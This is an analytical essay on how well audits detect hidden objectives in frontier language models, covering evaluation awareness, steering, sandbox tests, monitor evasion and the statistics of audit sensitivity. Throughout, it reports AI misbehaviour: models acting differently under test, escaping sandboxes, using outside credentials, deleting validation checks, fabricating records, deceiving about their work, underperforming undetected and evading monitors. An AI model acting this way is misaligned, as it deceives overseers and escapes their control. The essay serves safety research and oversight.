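Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings to see whether models act differently when they believe they are being tested. The models complied 18.0% of the time with no framing. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behave better under observation. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt raised the stakes.

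The study's only strong correlation was that models better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less in response to these framings (rank correlation −0.79), and adjusting for size barely altered this. This is also evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that such models will change their behaviour more when tested. However, none of the models had an implanted objective, so they had nothing in particular to hide.

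An auditor with access to the activations could try *steering* the model to act as though it were not being tested. She would add to the activations the direction that leads from tests to real use, much as Minder and colleagues added their activation differences. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. Li and colleagues list that work among several experiments where changing such directions altered safety-relevant behaviour.

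Steering can also work on models of other sizes, but the results depend on how it is done. In Nayan's experiments, steering one layer hardly affected three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once made it worse at recognising tests, lowering its AUROC by up to 0.123, and changed how often it complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Steering along random directions of the same kind had no such effect. Nayan and colleagues also report that Abdelnabi and Salem steered QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and raised the share of answers that mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0%. Steering the other way cut it to 0.8%. The two experiments measured different things, so we can't tell from them whether steering gets easier or harder with size.

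Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards real use made it safer, while steering it towards a test made it more willing to comply. Perhaps it treated a test as a situation where its actions had no consequences. A model hiding an objective from its testers should instead behave worse when steered towards real use. If an auditor steered a suspect model this way and its behaviour improved, the auditor could not tell whether the model had no hidden objective or the steering had failed to expose it.

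## Audits of frontier models and the step up from smaller test models

The same doubt applies to any audit of a frontier model that finds nothing. Developers report the tests they ran on their largest models and the problems they found. To interpret a negative result, readers also need to know how often those tests detect a problem that is present.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI run on their largest models

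Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's most comprehensive alignment test as an automated behavioural audit that runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that there were roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

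Anthropic also examines the model's internal states during these scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readouts connect an internal state to something the model did. One of these states is treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. For this state, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

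Interpretability tools can add to what behavioural tests reveal about full-size models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware of transgressing. But the analysts were studying misbehaviour they had already observed, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such behaviour to start from.

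Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports another test, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

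OpenAI relies more visibly on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September, reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A later OpenAI post, *How we measure alignment*, also describes auditor agents, which alter tasks and environments, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

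That post discusses the limits of each method but does not report how often the auditor agents find a planted flaw. The nearest published figures come from *AuditBench*, where an investigator agent working on 70-billion-parameter models succeeded in 22.3% to 58.0% of runs, depending on its tools. In 2024, Anthropic tested one white-box tool, probing, on behaviour planted in its own Claude-2-class sleeper agents, with near-perfect results. Those results are weak evidence about the 2026 method, which requires interpreting many internal states in much newer models instead of separating two sets of prompts.

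### Misses that came to light later

Developers sometimes learn what a search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, Anthropic discovered a set that the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The scan had therefore found three of the four known incidents, or 75%. This probably overstates the scan's sensitivity, since any undiscovered incident would lower the figure.

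OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

Other audits have found problems in frontier models serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive about what it had done and tended to push ahead without permission, according to an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But a model that misreports its work on many ordinary tasks is much easier to catch than one with the year backdoor, which could pass all 2,000 scenarios if none of them asked for code dated 2024.

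The same audit can therefore be very likely to catch one flaw and almost certain to miss another. Suppose test recognition invalidates 36% of the 2,000 scenarios, the share of Opus 5.5's transcripts that scored 6 or higher. About 1,280 scenarios remain, and a behaviour that appears in 1% of them would still occur about 13 times. This estimate would be too optimistic if the model recognised tests most easily in the scenarios most likely to elicit the behaviour.

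### How much a clean audit lowers the risk

Suppose that auditors think, before testing, that a model has a 10% chance of hiding an objective. The figure is only for illustration. Suppose also that their audit has a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of clean models. Among 1,000 such models, 900 are clean, and the audit clears 855 of them. It also clears some of the 100 flawed ones, and how many depends on its sensitivity $s$. The chance that a cleared model is hiding something is

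$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{0.1(1-s)}{0.1(1-s) + 0.9 \times 0.95}.$$

| Sensitivity | Flawed models cleared, out of 100 | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 10.0% | 10% |

A clean audit lowers the probability that a model is flawed by almost nine-tenths at a sensitivity of 0.9, but by only about a seventh at 0.2. In the last row, the audit flags flawed and clean models equally often, so its result provides no information about whether a model is flawed.

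Sensitivity still matters when the starting estimate is lower. If the auditors start at 1%, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.1% at a sensitivity of 0.9 and about 0.8% at a sensitivity of 0.2, so the remaining risk is about eight times higher with the weaker audit. If a developer reports a clean result without the audit's sensitivity, readers can't tell which estimate applies.

### Extending a trend from smaller models

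Researchers could measure sensitivity on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Kumar's four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, span a factor of 27. Mistral Large 4 (October 2026), a possible target, is a mixture-of-experts model with a reported 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on each token. If total parameters matter, it is about 39 times larger than the largest Gemma model, a bigger factor than the whole Gemma series spans. If active parameters matter, the factor is about 1.8, and the target is smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models in *AuditBench*.

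Outsiders can't do even this calculation for a closed model such as Opus 5.5 or Astra unless its developer publishes a parameter count. Without that count, they would not know how far they were extrapolating the trend from smaller models.

The line itself is also uncertain. A common way to fit one is to assume that the log odds of detection change steadily with the logarithm of size:

$$\log \frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N.$$

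Suppose a researcher finds a sensitivity of about 70% at each of the four Gemma sizes, so the best-fitting line is flat. Suppose also that each measurement has an error unrelated to model size, typically about ten percentage points, or 0.5 on the log-odds scale. An error that large is not a pessimistic assumption, since the choice of training recipe moved average success in *AuditBench* by 29 points, and the choice of layer may have moved one of Kumar's AUROC scores by more than 0.4.

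The standard error of a prediction at size $N_0$, again in log odds, is then

$$0.5 \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}},$$

where the $x_i$ are the logarithms of the four sizes, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $x_0$ is the logarithm of $N_0$. The second fraction grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the series, so a long extrapolation is much less certain than a short one.

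| Size that matters | Predicted sensitivity | 95% interval | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion (active) | 70% | 47–86% | 1.6–5.8% |
| 1.05 trillion (total) | 70% | 22–95% | 0.6–8.4% |

With total parameters, the interval covers nearly the whole range from an excellent audit to an almost useless one. These intervals also assume that the researcher knows how large the unrelated errors are. If she has to estimate that from the same four points, the interval for 1.05 trillion parameters runs from about 2% to over 99%, and it would be even wider with only three model sizes.

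Testing more model sizes, and more organisms at each size, would narrow the interval, but only if the linear trend continues. Measurements below 27 billion parameters can't rule out a sudden change above that size. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI has a related concern about *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. In guidelines quoted by The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls them an aspiration and says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes rigour difficult.

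The same caution applies to encouraging trends. A line through the results for Shenoy and colleagues' smallest and largest Qwen3 adapters, extended to 1.05 trillion parameters, reaches about 97%. But the models in that test had not learned to conceal their behaviour, so this extrapolation would badly mislead anyone worried about concealment.

### Building the test model from the frontier model

A developer can avoid extrapolating from smaller models by running a blind audit trial on altered copies of the frontier model itself, with the same tests it would use before a release. This gives an estimate of the tests' sensitivity at full size.

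The trial needs a fair number of copies. If auditors find the hidden behaviour in all $n$ of them, the 95% lower confidence limit on sensitivity is $0.05^{1/n}$. Ten successes out of ten show only that sensitivity is above 74%, and showing that it is above 90% takes 29 out of 29. The copies also have to differ in more than minor details, because finding 29 versions of one easy behaviour would not show that auditors can find a hard one.

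The developer also needs harmless decoys, or an auditor could score perfectly by flagging everything. Each decoy should have its own innocuous extra training, because untouched copies are all the same model. To show a specificity of at least 95%, the auditors would have to clear 59 out of 59 decoys. Every decoy also inherits any hidden objective the original model may have, so an auditor who flags a decoy might have made a real discovery.

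OpenAI has done something close to this with Astra, using instructions instead of training. When researchers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected. The researchers tested the frontier model itself, so there was no size gap, and they knew what the monitors should have found. OpenAI doesn't give a miss rate in its overview, but concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. The problem seems to have grown with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

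A model instructed to pursue an objective is an imperfect substitute for one trained to have it. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up on the gender secret suggests that a behaviour can be harder for a probe to detect when it is trained in than when the model is instructed to show it. The monitors' failures on Astra are more informative than successes would have been, because a monitor that misses an objective stated in the model's instructions may well miss a trained one too.

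Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models as one reason for a low prior on misalignment. The August edition similarly cites experience with adversarially designed training as evidence that severe, pervasive hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The reasoning is presumably that if people struggle to create such a model on purpose, ordinary training is unlikely to create one by accident.

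This could matter as much as a better audit. If it lowers the prior from 10% to 2%, a clean audit with a sensitivity of only 0.2 leaves a risk of 1.7%. That is close to the 1.2% left by a clean audit with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a 10% prior. But the argument also depends on detection, because a researcher who implanted a subtle flaw and failed to detect it would wrongly conclude that subtle flaws are hard to implant.

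### The gap that remains at the same size

Even a perfect trial on a model of the same size would measure only how well auditors find implanted objectives. An objective that arises during ordinary training may look different. It might leave a much fainter trace than the narrow training that Minder and colleagues studied, and it might be entangled with useful skills, so that no single direction or feature corresponds to it.

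A trial meant to predict how well auditors will do on objectives that arise naturally should also withhold the checkpoint from before the objective was implanted, because auditors may not have a clean checkpoint when the objective is a natural one.

A same-size trial that used models trained not to confess, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, could also underestimate how often auditors would find a naturally acquired aim. Such an aim would not necessarily come with that training.

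Developers might narrow the gap by letting a model acquire the flaw for itself, for example by rewarding it in training environments with graders that it can exploit. But then nobody would know exactly what the model had learned. A judge can easily mark an auditor's answer when the right answer is "insecure code in 2024", but marking is much harder when the model has picked up a loose mixture of habits, as with the 52 habits in the replica of Marks's model.

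Auditors can also test one method on natural failures found by another. OpenAI says that failures elicited by its auditor agents let it check whether its safeguards would still detect them. If the agents elicit 20 failures and the safeguards flag 12, the safeguards' estimated sensitivity is 60%. But if there are another 20 failures that neither method can find, the true sensitivity is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The estimate is reliable only if the two methods miss different failures.

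### Cost, secrecy and outside access

The human labour for a large same-size trial looks manageable. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, auditing 29 altered copies and 59 decoys would take about 4,200 hours, roughly two and a half years of work for one person. Automated auditors could do much of this work, which would reduce the hours but raise computing costs. But the blue team misclassified most of its models with this amount of effort, so a convincing trial might need considerably more.

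Keeping the altered copies contained may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Dozens of frontier models deliberately given harmful aims would need at least the same precautions. A developer could instead implant harmless aims, such as promoting an invented company, but then the trial would not test whether a model behaves more carefully when its aim is dangerous.

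Outside evaluators usually have too little access to run such a trial. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 through an interface for 10 business days before the model's release. It focused on whether the model would speed up AI research, and its summary explicitly does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version. The test is therefore evidence about capabilities, not an independent check for hidden objectives.

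In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deeper access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
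| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's remit comes closest to measuring sensitivity, because one of the four claims Apollo will assess is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. It will have access to unreleased models and training checkpoints, and the tools and compute to run its own tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

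thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but points out that the arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from that promise, and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

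Developers have less reason to keep detection rates secret than training data or weights. A developer could report how many altered copies auditors examined, what kinds of behaviour those copies had, how many of them the auditors identified, and how many false alarms there were. Readers could use those figures in the calculation above without learning how to build the model.

### When several kinds of evidence weaken together

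Developers base their conclusions on more than a single audit. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* gives four reasons to doubt that its models have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. Anthropic judges that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that experience with adversarial training and the details of how the models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely". It concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Combining evidence this way is reasonable, but how much it should lower the estimated risk depends on whether one reason can fail without the others failing too.

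Take three audits, each with a sensitivity of 0.5. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss the same one is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Now suppose that nobody knows how well the tools work on very large models. There is an even chance that scale has left them intact, with a sensitivity of 0.8 each, or weakened them all to 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of three misses is

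$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^3 = 0.26.$$

With the same 10% prior and independent false alarms at 5% per audit, three clean results leave a 1.6% chance that the model has a flaw if the tools are independent, and a 3.3% chance if they may weaken together. Each additional tool reduces the risk by less. Ten independent audits would all miss a flaw about 0.1% of the time. If the ten may have weakened together, they would all miss it about 5% of the time, almost entirely because scale may have weakened every one of them.

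Evaluation awareness may be a weakness these audits share, whatever its relation to parameter count. A model that recognises tests could behave well in Anthropic's scenarios, under OpenAI's auditor agents and in simulated deployments, where inconsistent tool responses can give the simulation away. Cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for reporting how often awareness influenced a choice but giving little or no estimate of how behaviour changed as a result, so a reader doesn't know which way to adjust the audit's findings. The direction isn't obvious, because OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what was expected of them in an evaluation respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test still had some value for comparing them.

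Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, and white-box tools may detect that a model recognises a test even when it never says so. However, monitors that rely on the chain of thought become less useful as models get better at controlling what they write there, and a readout of internal states may fail to represent a concept that the auditor needs. But these methods fail for different enough reasons that combining them should be more reliable than using several versions of the same behavioural test.

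A sandbox could limit the harm even if every audit failed, because it can restrict what a model does without identifying its hidden aim. But more capable models are also harder to contain, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Greater capability could therefore weaken detection and containment at the same time. With same-size model organisms, a developer could directly measure how often detection tools miss the same cases, provided that auditors ran every tool on the same altered copies and recorded which copies each tool missed.
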